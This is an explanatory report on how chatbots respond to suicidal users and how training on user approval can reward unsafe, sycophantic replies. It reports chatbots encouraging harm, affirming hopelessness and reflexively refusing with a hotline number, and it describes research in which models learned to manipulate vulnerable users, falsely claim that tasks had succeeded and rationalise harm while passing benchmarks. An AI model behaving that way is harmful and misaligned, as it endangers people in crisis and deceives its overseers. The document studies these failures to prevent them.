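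The World Health Organization credits the guidelines with a 75% fall in suicides in that setting and a 20% fall in Vienna's overall suicide rate. The first figure is believable, but the second is harder to accept because 16 fewer cases in half a year are far too few to lower the rate of a city of about 1.5 million people by a fifth. The calmer coverage would also have had to prevent many deaths elsewhere in the city. The 2013 review *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* found no comparable test of reporting guidance at any other site.

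Evidence for the conversational guidance is more limited. In a pilot study of the original #chatsafe campaign, *Can a social media intervention improve online communication about suicide?*, young people felt more confident about communicating safely and more willing to intervene, and the gains lasted four weeks. The pilot had no control group. In a second pilot, *Acceptability and Potential Impact of the #chatsafe Suicide Postvention Response*, most participants gained confidence, but about a third became less inclined to respond to others. Neither pilot measured whether the people receiving support felt better or were safer.

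So the case for applying each of these rules to chatbots depends mostly on whether the reason for it still holds in a private chat.

### The media rules in a private chat

When a user asks a chatbot for an account of a celebrity's suicide, or for help with a school essay or short story about suicide, the chatbot is acting much like a publisher, and the media guidelines apply almost unchanged. They need more interpretation when users are talking about themselves.

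The reason for withholding details of methods and locations applies directly to private conversations, because such details can endanger someone at risk regardless of how many other people read them. A chatbot should arguably be stricter than a newspaper. Editors may mention a method when they judge that the public needs to know, but that justification doesn't apply to a private conversation.

However, the rule limits what the chatbot writes, not what the user may disclose. Moderators remove posts that mention a plan because other vulnerable people might read them. A private chat has no other readers, so this is not a reason for a chatbot to end the conversation when a user mentions a plan. Someone trying to help also needs to know about the plan.

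The rules on headlines, page placement and photographs have no clear counterpart in a private conversation, since their purpose is to limit how many people notice a story and how striking they find it. The rule on repetition has a loose counterpart. A conversation that returns to death for hours might do harm even if every reply were acceptable by itself, but the research on media coverage doesn't measure that. The rule that journalists should not publish suicide notes carries over as a rule that a chatbot should not help to write them.

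In a chat, the rule against presenting suicide as a solution becomes a rule against endorsing the user's hopelessness. A newspaper breaks the rule by implying that death brought someone relief. A chatbot can do something similar without mentioning death, by agreeing with a user who is thinking about suicide that nothing will ever improve. This confirms the belief that makes suicide look like a way out, and the chatbot has no basis for the prediction. The World Health Organization points out that acute suicide risk is often short-lived and that many people who survive near-fatal attempts are later glad to be alive.

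The related rule against normalising suicide is mostly compatible with good listening if the listener keeps thoughts and actions apart. The National Suicide Prevention Alliance wants people to hear that their feelings are all right, and Orygen's guide says that safe personal stories can normalise experiences, but journalists should not make suicide look like a normal response to hardship. It may be easier for someone to talk if they hear that many people have suicidal thoughts and that having them is nothing to be ashamed of. But telling them that anyone in their position would want to die presents suicide as the natural result of their circumstances.

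Single-cause explanations need similar care, because a user in distress will often give one reason for feeling as they do. A chatbot needn't correct them, and lecturing them on the many causes of suicide would be poor listening. It can acknowledge that losing a home is devastating without agreeing that the loss makes life not worth living. Moderators should also match the person's language, so a chatbot can say "died by suicide" itself without objecting when a grieving user says "committed suicide".

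The advice to share recovery stories only partly fits a private conversation with a chatbot. Journalists can report what happened to real people, but a chatbot has never had a suicidal crisis and would deceive the user if it invented one. It could point to a real person's story, but it should first find out whether the user wants to hear one, since such stories may not suit everyone.

Information about where to get help remains useful, as does the advice to keep the list short. A newspaper has to print the same details for every reader, but a chatbot can ask what the user has already tried. If someone doesn't want to use a particular service, the National Suicide Prevention Alliance recommends acknowledging their reasons while exploring whether they might try again. This approach falls between those of the least and most persistent chatbots in the audit by Nepal and colleagues.

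### What clinical practice adds

Clinicians ask directly about suicidal thoughts, but media guidelines don't cover such questions because journalists can't ask their readers. Many people fear that asking will put the idea into someone's head. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 studies, none of which found a statistically significant rise in suicidal ideation among participants who had been asked about it. A meta-analysis, *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (DeCou and Schumann, 2018), also found no significant harm. The participants were answering researchers and clinicians, so the reviews don't directly cover a question from a chatbot, but they give no reason to expect the question itself to do harm.

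Guidance for peers is less settled. Thorn and colleagues tell readers that asking directly doesn't increase distress or risk, and an Orygen tip sheet says it is fine to ask. But neither #chatsafe panel endorsed asking as a recommendation, although the first edition of the guide had included it. Robinson and colleagues accept that this leaves a gap. The panels may have been reluctant to make teenagers responsible for asking a friend and then coping with the answer. That would be a sensible concern, but it isn't a reason for a chatbot not to ask.

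The National Suicide Prevention Alliance suggests asking short questions, such as whether the person is talking about suicide, how long they have felt this way and whether they are alone. Without asking, a chatbot has to guess what kind of help the person needs. Someone with suicidal thoughts but no immediate risk needs room to talk and information about further support. Someone with a plan or clear intent needs one-to-one crisis support from a trained professional, and someone who has already acted needs emergency medical care.

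Listening comes before advice. *How to talk someone out of suicide over text?*, from the charity Rethink Mental Illness, tells people not to try to fix the other person's problems and not to minimise them. This is hard for a chatbot because users usually want it to solve problems, and a reply full of suggestions looks helpful. But such a reply can also give the impression that the chatbot wants to move on.

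Clinicians often write a safety plan with the person, preferably before the next crisis. The plan sets out what the person can do when they feel suicidal, and typically covers the signs that a crisis is starting, things that have helped before, people to be with or call, and professional services. A chatbot can ask whether the user already has a plan and help them follow it. Writing a new plan is closer to the therapeutic work that the National Suicide Prevention Alliance reserves for people with professional training.

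Clinicians also try to put distance between a person in crisis and anything they might use to harm themselves. Because acute risk often passes, a delay may be enough to get someone through the most dangerous period. Talking about this in a private conversation means coming close to the subject of methods, which a newspaper would leave out. A chatbot can still follow the rule on methods by speaking generally, for instance by suggesting that the user ask someone they trust to look after anything they are worried about having nearby. It doesn't need to give examples, which could supply the information it should withhold.

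Finally, clinicians encourage connection to other people by asking who the person has in their life and whether one of them could come over or talk on the phone. A helpline is a good fallback, but a sister or neighbour can stay for the evening. A moderator or friend can also call the emergency services on someone's behalf, whereas an ordinary chatbot can only urge the user to call or to bring in someone who will.

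### One message, three replies

Suppose someone opens a conversation late in the evening by writing that they lost their job in the spring, have been telling their sister everything is fine, and are tired of pretending things will get better. They don't mention suicide. They may only be exhausted, or they may be in danger, and the message alone isn't enough to tell which.

In one possible reply, the chatbot says it can't discuss this and gives the number of a crisis line. A second reply warmly acknowledges the job loss and the strain of pretending, then agrees that after such a year there is little reason to expect anything better. In a third, the chatbot acknowledges how tiring it must be to hide this from a sister, says that the last part of the message is worrying, and asks plainly whether the person is having thoughts of suicide. It also gives one crisis line, asks whether the sister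 or someone else could be with them tonight, and invites them to keep talking.

| Rule | Where it comes from | Refusal with a hotline number | Agreement with the hopelessness | Reply that meets both kinds of guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out methods and locations | Media guidance | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Don't present suicide as a solution or endorse hopelessness | Media guidance, adapted | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps |
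| Don't reduce distress to one cause | Media guidance, adapted | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps |
| Say where to get help | Media guidance | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps |
| Listen and acknowledge feelings | Peer guidance and clinical practice | Breaks | Keeps in part | Keeps |
| Ask directly about suicidal thoughts | Clinical practice | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps |
| Encourage contact with people the user knows | Clinical practice | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps |

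The refusal follows every media rule in the table, so a developer who checked replies only against the media guidelines would pass it. It would work well as a note at the end of a newspaper article. As a reply to someone who has just admitted something they hide from their sister, though, it is close to the template message that moderators should avoid, and it gives the chatbot no new information about the danger.

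The second reply would be harder to catch automatically. It mentions neither a method nor death, so a filter that searched for dangerous words would find nothing. Its first half is good listening, and the harm is in one sentence of agreement. A reviewer would need to read the user's message as well as the reply to recognise that harm.

Neither the refusal nor the agreement prepares the chatbot for what the user writes next. If the user answers the third reply by saying they're worn out but not thinking about suicide, the chatbot can keep listening and talk about telling the sister the truth. If they have thoughts of suicide but no plan or intent, it can ask what has helped before and encourage them to talk soon to someone they trust or a professional. If they have a plan, the priority is to get a trained person involved immediately, keep someone with them and put distance between them and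 anything they might use. If they ignore the question, the chatbot should gently ask again, because a change of subject doesn't show that they're safe.

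## Why a person in crisis may approve of an unsafe reply

The person who wrote late in the evening about losing their job might well prefer the reply that was warm, asked nothing of them, and confirmed what they already believed. That wouldn't mean they wanted to come to harm. Several ordinary reactions to distress could lead someone to approve of a reply that works against them. Some of these reactions are better supported than others, and the evidence comes from clinicians' descriptions and people's later accounts, not from ratings given during a suicidal crisis.

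### Narrowed thinking and relief

In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, the psychiatrist Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself. Whiteside compares a suicidal crisis to tunnel vision, in which attention narrows to escaping the pain, while hope, problem-solving and memories of having coped before become hard to reach. The person would need those same abilities to respond to a suggestion that things may improve. If Whiteside is right, a reply that agrees with their hopelessness may seem to them both kinder and more accurate than a hopeful one.

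This is an experienced clinician's description, not an experiment. It fits a pattern called help negation, in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. Nepal and colleagues cite this pattern as a reason to expect people to turn down a first referral. But the pattern doesn't show that narrowed thinking is what makes people less willing to seek help.

Whiteside also says that people in this state want relief much more than they want to die. Agreement could plausibly provide some relief, because the person no longer has to defend their despair. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, however, 73.8% of participants had experienced sycophancy from a chatbot, and they rejected it more firmly than any other behaviour. Those who had experienced more of it also reported worse outcomes (a correlation of 0.39).

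That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that distressed people simply enjoy agreement. However, participants could only report the sycophancy they noticed. Someone who took a chatbot's agreement for understanding would probably have called it warmth, so the survey can't rule out that people approve of agreement because it brings relief.

### Fear of judgement and of losing control

There is stronger evidence that people want to talk without being judged, because many say so. In the same survey, 53.0% gave worry about judgement or misunderstanding as a reason for turning to AI. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 people who had used AI during a mental health crisis. A third of them had feared judgement from the people they might otherwise have told. Only four described active suicidal ideation at the time, so the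 study is mainly about other kinds of crisis.

Someone who chose a chatbot to avoid judgement may hear a gentle challenge as criticism. A chatbot that just answers the question doesn't seem to judge them, even if the answer is unsafe. But neither study tested whether people who want to avoid judgement rate unsafe answers higher.

Some people also fear what others will do if they disclose suicidal thoughts. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% of participants had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried that nobody would look after him if they were hospitalized. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a hospital against their will, and that helplines sometimes call the police when they judge the danger to be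 imminent.

Someone who fears a police visit may hear a question about whether they have a plan as the first step towards one, and may feel safer with a reply that skips the question. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no chatbot company that referred self-harm cases to law enforcement, but a user may not know that. The question might be easier to accept if the chatbot explained what will and won't happen after the user answers.

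### Rating a reply before anything has happened

People usually rate a reply soon after reading it, before they can know what it led to. Whiteside points out that people in crisis don't realise how unlikely they are to feel the same way in a few days, or even a few hours.

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, asked 32 users and 21 mental health professionals to rate written scenarios in which a chatbot had refused to engage with someone seeking support. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), the refusals averaged 3.49 for their effect within the first few hours and 4.07 for their effect over days or longer. These ratings reflect the effects participants expected, not observed outcomes.

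One man whom Tang and colleagues interviewed was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but he later decided that the reply had been right and wished he had listened earlier. A thumbs-down at the time would have recorded his anger but not his later opinion.

### Validation and agreement

Suppose someone writes that they are a burden to their family. A validating reply would acknowledge how painful that feeling is and how lonely it must be to hide it from their family, while an agreeing reply would accept that they really are a burden. The difference matters because, according to the interpersonal theory of suicide, a widely used psychological account, believing that one is a burden is one of the experiences that can contribute to suicidal desire.

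Flatly contradicting the person might sound dismissive, but a chatbot can avoid doing so without agreeing with them. Saltz and Leibowicz describe how skilled clinicians validate the pain and then gently question the belief, perhaps by inviting the patient to look at the evidence for it with them.

In *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces Through the Lens of Interpersonal Theory* (2026), psychologists reviewed AI replies to 200 posts, checking whether each reply offered emotional validation and whether it avoided reinforcing distorted or unhelpful thoughts. A reply can do well on one and badly on the other, even within a few words. In her essay for Speaking of Suicide, Freedenthal recounts asking ChatGPT how it might answer someone who felt worthless and like a burden. Its sample reply began by expressing understanding and then went along with the person's belief.

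A thumbs-up can't show whether a user liked a reply's validation or its agreement, because it is a single judgement of the whole reply. In a simple model, a user likes the validation by an amount *v* and the agreement by an amount *a*, and gives a thumbs-up whenever *v* + *a* is greater than zero. If *v* is 2, they give a thumbs-up when *a* is 1, because they liked both, and also when *a* is −1, because they disliked the agreement but were grateful to be listened to.

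The rating therefore doesn't show whether the agreement pleased or bothered the user. Collecting more ratings wouldn't solve this if the replies that validate best are usually also the ones that agree. Asking users to choose between two replies could isolate the effect of agreement, but only if both replies validated them equally well and were otherwise alike. If the choice is between warm agreement and a cold referral, someone may pick the agreement purely for its warmth.

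### What people say about chatbots

Many people say chatbots helped them. In the study by Ajmani and colleagues, 79% of participants were satisfied with the conversation they described, and 60% afterwards took a step the researchers considered positive. These participants used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, sought professional care, or talked to a friend or relative. One person used the chatbot to get through the night and called their therapist in the morning. The researchers recruited people through a mental health charity and asked for their most memorable experience, so the study can't show how often such conversations go well, or what people would have done without the chatbot.

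Freedenthal cites another study in which 3% of participants said, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. One of her readers, who had lost her partner to suicide, valued being able to say she felt suicidal without anyone calling the police. In Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), *It happened to be the perfect thing*, 19 people who had used chatbots spoke of an emotional sanctuary but also wanted better safety guardrails.

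Other people report harm. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to self-harm and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These figures depend on how the adolescents understood the replies, but they are too high to dismiss as a few unusual cases.

The same person can also be both helped and harmed. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 74.8% of respondents found their conversations helpful or relieving often or very often, and only 3.0% found them harmful that often. Yet 54.0% said that a chatbot had at some point normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. The share was 66.7% among those with active thoughts of suicide in the past year and 44.1% among those without.

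People with and without suicidal ideation nevertheless reported similar benefits. They may have forgiven an occasional bad reply from something they found useful, or not seen the bad replies as bad. Either way, a company that measured only user satisfaction would miss the difference in what the two groups had been exposed to.

### How people receive referrals

Reports about crisis lines and scripted referrals are often negative. None of the 53 people in Ajmani and colleagues' study said they had contacted a helpline after talking to the chatbot, even when it repeatedly recommended one. One participant found the repetition so frustrating that they gave up and went to sleep. More than half had never tried a helpline, so many of them were not speaking from bad experiences with one. Ajmani and colleagues also cite evidence that helplines reduce immediate risk for people who use them.

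Tang and colleagues heard more specific complaints. One man felt "infantilized" when a chatbot told him to see a doctor, because he already knew he could. A woman worried that calling 988 might bring police to her door, and felt that the service had invaded her privacy by checking her location during an earlier contact. On Freedenthal's site, a reader who had tried Gemini complained that it offered only a hotline, which he thought existed to relieve other people of guilt.

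A badly handled reply may harm some people. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* (2026), an audit at a Nigerian clinic, found three patients who reported worse suicidal ideation after chatbot conversations that felt rejecting or invalidating. Three reports can't establish how common this is or whether the conversations caused it. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues more generally that an abrupt refusal can cause psychological harm by cutting off someone who has come to rely on the conversation.

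People with suicidal thoughts may still want referrals. Participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues endorsed suggestions of professional or crisis support more strongly than any other chatbot behaviour. When they ranked six possible replies to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts, their favourite acknowledged the person first and then showed standard crisis resources. They were divided on immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

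Varadarajan and colleagues turned these rankings into a score from −3 (always preferred continued conversation) to +3 (always preferred crisis resources or a handover to a human). The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal ideation in the past year, +0.54 among those with some, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. On average, the people at highest risk were almost evenly balanced between the two approaches rather than opposed to outside help, so the wording of a referral could make a considerable difference.

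The kind of referral may matter too. People whose chatbots had suggested professional help were no more likely to report contacting a professional, but those whose chatbots had suggested a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. This is only an association, and people with supportive friends may be more likely to get such suggestions. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, chatbots urged outside help in 8,818 replies after the user had refused it, but asked what made it hard to seek in only 2.0% of them. Repeating the phone number doesn't address a lack of privacy at home or a fear of the police.

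### Do users and clinicians disagree about the same replies?

The most useful study would have clinicians and people who have been through a suicidal crisis rate the same replies, including some unsafe ones. None of the research discussed here did this, and the results of the closest studies are mixed.

The mental health professionals surveyed by Tang and colleagues rated refusals as more helpful than users did (4.07 versus 3.64). This is consistent with clinicians giving more weight to safety. But the scenarios covered many kinds of mental health support, the two groups received them in different ways, and with only 53 people, a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

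In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), Wang, Keedy and colleagues asked 150 users and 23 licensed therapists to rate answers to questions that people had posted on a counselling website. Each question had one answer from a therapist and one from a chatbot, and the raters didn't know that AI had written any of them. Both groups considered the chatbots' answers clearer, more supportive and more respectful. However, the researchers had checked the answers for harmful content beforehand, so the study didn't test how people rate warm replies that are unsafe. Although participants rated the chatbots' answers higher, 74% said they would rather go to a human therapist for their own support, which suggests that people can like an answer without trusting its source.

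*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how experts, crowd workers and language models judged empathy in conversations. It found that the models agreed with the experts more reliably than the crowd workers did, which suggests that untrained raters notice different things from experts, although the study was not about suicide.

*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) does include suicide, but it doesn't compare users to clinicians. It asked people about past experiences of suicidality, partner violence or substance misuse, and had two language models assess the risk in each account. The models were less accurate on suicidality than on the other two subjects, judged against how serious participants thought their situation had been. Yet most participants found the models' responses accurate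 and empathic, and their ratings didn't differ between subjects, so approval apparently didn't fall where accuracy did. The study excluded anyone currently at risk, so even this result comes from people looking back.

### Should training follow these ratings?

The argument against training on a crisis user's approval of an unsafe reply has three premises:

1. Some users in crisis approve of unsafe replies.
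2. Their ratings don't reflect their settled interests, meaning what they would want for themselves once the crisis had passed and they knew what the reply had led to.
3. Training should not follow ratings that don't reflect the settled interests of the people who gave them.

The first premise requires only that some users in crisis reward unsafe replies, which is very likely given how many people talk to chatbots in distress. There is little evidence that most do. People in crisis are often ambivalent. A clinician interviewed by Ajmani and colleagues said that they may be considering both suicide and getting help, and a safe reply can appeal to the part of them that wants help.

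Freedenthal describes an anonymous essay by a woman who told ChatGPT that she had decided to end her life. ChatGPT disputed her reasons one by one, drawing on things she had told it in earlier conversations, and she credits it with saving her life. A developer who discarded every rating from crisis conversations would also lose approval like hers, for replies that disagree with the user.

The second premise is convincing when a user gives a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees with their hopelessness, because the feeling behind the rating may pass within hours. It is much less convincing when a user gives a thumbs-down to a scripted referral. One of the clinicians interviewed by Tang and colleagues warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude from a refusal that even the AI didn't want to help. Saltz and Leibowicz say that ending the conversation and displaying a crisis number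 isn't necessarily adequate support by clinical standards. A user who marks down that kind of reply may be making the same judgement as a clinician. But the rating alone can't distinguish that user from one who objects to any mention of help, however kindly the chatbot puts it.

The third premise can be criticized as paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Most people with suicidal ideation can make decisions about their own lives, and many are not in crisis when they rate a reply. Their fears about seeking professional help can also be well founded. Tang and colleagues point to documented cases in which police responded to a call for mental health support and the encounter ended badly. If a company discounts what these people say because they have suicidal thoughts, it treats them much as they feared a professional would.

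But ignoring a rating restricts someone far less than sending the police or admitting them to hospital. The user can still say what they like and end the conversation whenever they want. Once a company trains on a rating, the rating also affects the replies other people get. Respect for autonomy supports letting someone decide about their own life much more strongly than it supports letting them decide what a chatbot should tell a stranger in crisis.

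Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities in emotional support from AI. Respectful pushback averaged 4.21 out of 5 and crisis detection 4.16, both slightly above emotional warmth at 3.99. A company that trained its chatbot to challenge hopelessness gently would be doing roughly what these users asked for, even if some of them might not welcome it in the moment.

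A company might still use the idea of settled interests to dismiss any rating it finds inconvenient. The third premise is easier to defend if the company discounts ratings based on what the reply did, not on who rated it. Approval of a reply that endorses hopelessness then shouldn't count in the reply's favour, whether or not the user was in crisis, and a complaint that a referral was cold or useless should count even from someone at high risk.

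## How approval ratings become training reward and change replies

A thumbs-up changes a chatbot only if the developer turns it into a number and trains on it. How much it changes depends on what else goes into the reward signal, and on how reliably the developer can recognise an unsafe reply. A simple formula shows how these fit together:

R = wₛS + wᵤU

R is the reward for a reply, S is its safety score, and U is user approval, defined here as the share of users who would give the reply a thumbs-up. The weights wₛ and wᵤ set how much S and U count. Two terms are enough to produce the conflict, but real training rewards have more. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, fit with the company's published rules for model behaviour, safety, and whether users like the reply.

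### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that in crisis conversations 70% of users would approve of a reply that affirms their hopelessness, and 50% would approve of a safe reply. The affirming reply then earns 0.2wᵤ more for approval but loses wₛ if the safety grader deducts 1 point. Its total reward is higher only when 0.2wᵤ is greater than wₛ, so the developer would have to weight approval more than five times as heavily as safety, which few would do on purpose.

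Now suppose the affirming reply is as subtle as the warm one to the person who had lost their job, so the grader takes off only 0.1. The affirming reply then gets the higher reward whenever wᵤ is more than half of wₛ. A developer could weight safety almost twice as heavily as approval and still train the chatbot towards the unsafe reply.

In general, the unsafe reply wins when wᵤ/wₛ is greater than the safety points it loses divided by the approval it gains. A grader that misses nine-tenths of the harm therefore does as much damage as a tenfold increase in the weight on approval. (The ratios of 5 and 0.5 have no wider meaning, since they depend on the units of S and U.)

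Companies usually test a new model on a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. In this A/B test, they randomly assign people to the old or new model and compare the averages. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is a crisis conversation, and the new model gives the affirming reply in all of them, overall approval changes by 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.0002.

An ordinary test would not detect a change that small. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test at Meta with at least 1 million prompts in each group. If every reply in a test of that size got a rating, and about 60% of the ratings were positive, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about ±0.0014, seven times the change. An 80% chance of detecting the change would require about 94 million ratings in each group.

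A bigger test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the change raises approval. With enough data, the company would have statistically significant evidence that users prefer the new model. If it looked only at crisis conversations, about 90 ratings per group would make the difference obvious, but the change would still look like an improvement until somebody read the replies.

### Why rarity does not protect people in crisis

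Conversations too rare to change the average in an A/B test can still affect training, because training compares possible replies to the same message instead of averaging over all conversations.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the standard mathematical description of this kind of training. If training worked perfectly, the finished model would choose its replies according to

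π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(βR(x, y))

where x is the conversation so far, y is a possible reply, π₀ is the model before this stage of training, and β is how hard the training pushes towards high reward. The formula applies to each conversation separately, and how common the conversation is doesn't appear in it.

In the invented example, suppose both weights are 1, so the subtle affirming reply scores 0.1 higher than the safe one, and the original model gave the two replies equally often. The affirming reply's share then rises from 50% to 52% when β is 1, 73% when β is 10, and 95% when β is 30. These shares are the same whether such conversations make up 1 in 10 of the total or 1 in 1,000.

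In real training, a rare kind of conversation gets fewer updates, and the model carries over habits from common ones. Those habits offer some protection if the model can't tell a crisis from ordinary sadness. Suppose agreeing with gloomy remarks lowers approval by 0.01 in each of 999 ordinary conversations and raises it by 0.2 in the one crisis conversation. A model that treats them all alike would lose a total of 9.79 by agreeing, so training teaches it not to agree. But a model that recognises the crisis can agree only in that conversation and gain the full 0.2.

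People in crisis often write things that reveal their distress. A chatbot needs to notice this to offer help, so developers can't solve the problem by making models worse at recognising distress. At ChatGPT's scale, 1 in 1,000 conversations is still a very large number of examples to learn from.

### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of user ratings affecting a real chatbot. In late April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

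OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Only the ratio of the weights matters in the formula, so raising the weight on approval has the same effect as lowering the weight on whatever opposes it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the weights or what the primary signal measured, so outsiders can't calculate how much the ratio changed.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

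User approval was therefore used twice, first as a reward and then as evidence that the reward had worked. If users rate agreeable replies more highly, an A/B test that relies on ratings will score those replies more highly too. Only the expert testers partly caught the problem, but they had just a vague impression, and the numbers were favourable.

OpenAI began the release on April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

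OpenAI says that besides flattering people, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health. Reinforcing negative emotions comes close to affirming hopelessness. The company says its safety checks include questions about suicide, but it did not report how the update performed on them or how it affected conversations about suicide. This gap is important because plaintiffs suing OpenAI cite the update. Replies to people in crisis may well have got worse, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish that they did.

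It also doesn't establish that the ratings were the main cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training the same model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the obvious way to check. It noted that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in general, so retellings that blame only the thumbs ratings make a stronger claim than the company did.

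### An early experiment with simulated users

Researchers had already shown that something similar could happen under controlled conditions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and put it through a repeated loop:

1. The model replies to a fresh batch of simulated users.
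2. A second language model plays each user and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The conversations in the top sixteenth count as thumbs-up, and those in the bottom sixteenth count as thumbs-down.
4. A training method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which can learn from single ratings instead of comparisons, makes the model more likely to write the top replies and less likely to write the bottom ones. The updated model then starts the next round.

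The simulated users treated the model as a therapist, asked it for advice on a risky choice, asked it to book something, or raised political topics. Some were gameable, meaning they gave positive feedback to harmful replies. When all were gameable, the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, though it had rarely behaved that way before. In the therapy-style conversations, it began encouraging whatever harmful habit the user wanted to continue.

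It isn't realistic for every user to reward harm, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of therapy-style users who did to 2%. The model learned to encourage harm in those users and behaved appropriately with the other 98%. They saw little sign of the effect weakening as the share fell, though 2% is still 20 times the 1 in 1,000 in the worked example.

The model could tell the users apart because each conversation came with a background note, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, Williams and colleagues removed this clue and made the two groups differ only in their favourite colour, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster.

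In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model could identify gameable users only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. When the clues were poor, it also behaved harmfully toward some users who had never rewarded such behavior.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by mixing general safety data into each training round, where it made up as much as 75% of the training data, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. A likely reason is that the safety data mostly covered other situations, so it didn't lower the reward for the replies that gameable users liked.

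They also had another language model filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but sometimes the model switched to subtler manipulation. For example, a model trained without the filter learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, while one trained with it learned to steer them away from wanting the booking. In the therapy-style conversations, the filter removed much of the obvious harm from the training data, but the model could still learn harmful behavior from borderline cases that got through. These cases are like the subtle reply in the worked example, which loses only 0.1 points for safety.

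Public benchmarks mostly failed to detect the problem. The trained models generally scored about the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference at all. This is unsurprising because the benchmarks rarely contained the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not fix the therapy-style conversations, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have been falsely reassured.

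The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When Williams and colleagues had the model reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, so someone checking the reasoning for bad intentions would have found few.

None of the scenarios involved suicide or self-harm, so applying the results to suicide is an extrapolation. The therapy-style conversations covered 12 topics, such as drinking, gambling, anger and social isolation. Developers train models harder against unsafe replies about suicide than against encouragement to overspend, which should make such replies harder to learn. But a model may also recognise a person in crisis more easily than a person distinguished only by a favourite colour.

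The experiment also used only simulated users, who were instructed to reward encouragement, whereas real people in crisis are more ambivalent. The models were small by current standards. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but today's leading models are much more capable and have had far more safety training. None of the later studies discussed here repeated the experiment on a leading model. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work and that some obvious defences can fail, but not how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

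### Training on real reactions at Meta

In the closest test with real users, Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on reactions to Meta's chatbot. Users gave a heart, called a Love reaction, to about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for Love.

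In the live test, the model with a Love weight of 0.1 got 9.7% more Love reactions than the model with none, but its helpfulness score fell 4%. With a weight of 0.3, Love reactions rose 28% and helpfulness fell 16%. Safety scores also fell somewhat, by similar amounts in both models. Han and colleagues found that love and safety were negatively correlated, partly because people rarely give a Love reaction to a refusal, even when refusing is right. Filtering such cases out of the reward model's training data made little difference, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

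Each of the three reward models scored only replies to its own set of prompts, so their scores were not added together for every reply. The safety set contained prompts intended to provoke harmful replies, and the Love set contained messages from ordinary use. A message from someone in distress could easily end up in the Love set, where its reply would earn reward for approval alone, as though wₛ were zero. The safety training might still carry over to that conversation, but Williams and colleagues' results with mixed-in safety data are a reason not to count on it.

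The models became more cheerful and said goodbye more often, which isn't quite what the worked example would suggest. People tend to use hearts to close a conversation, so the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% at the highest Love weight. Both models trained on Love also asked about half as many questions at the end of their replies.

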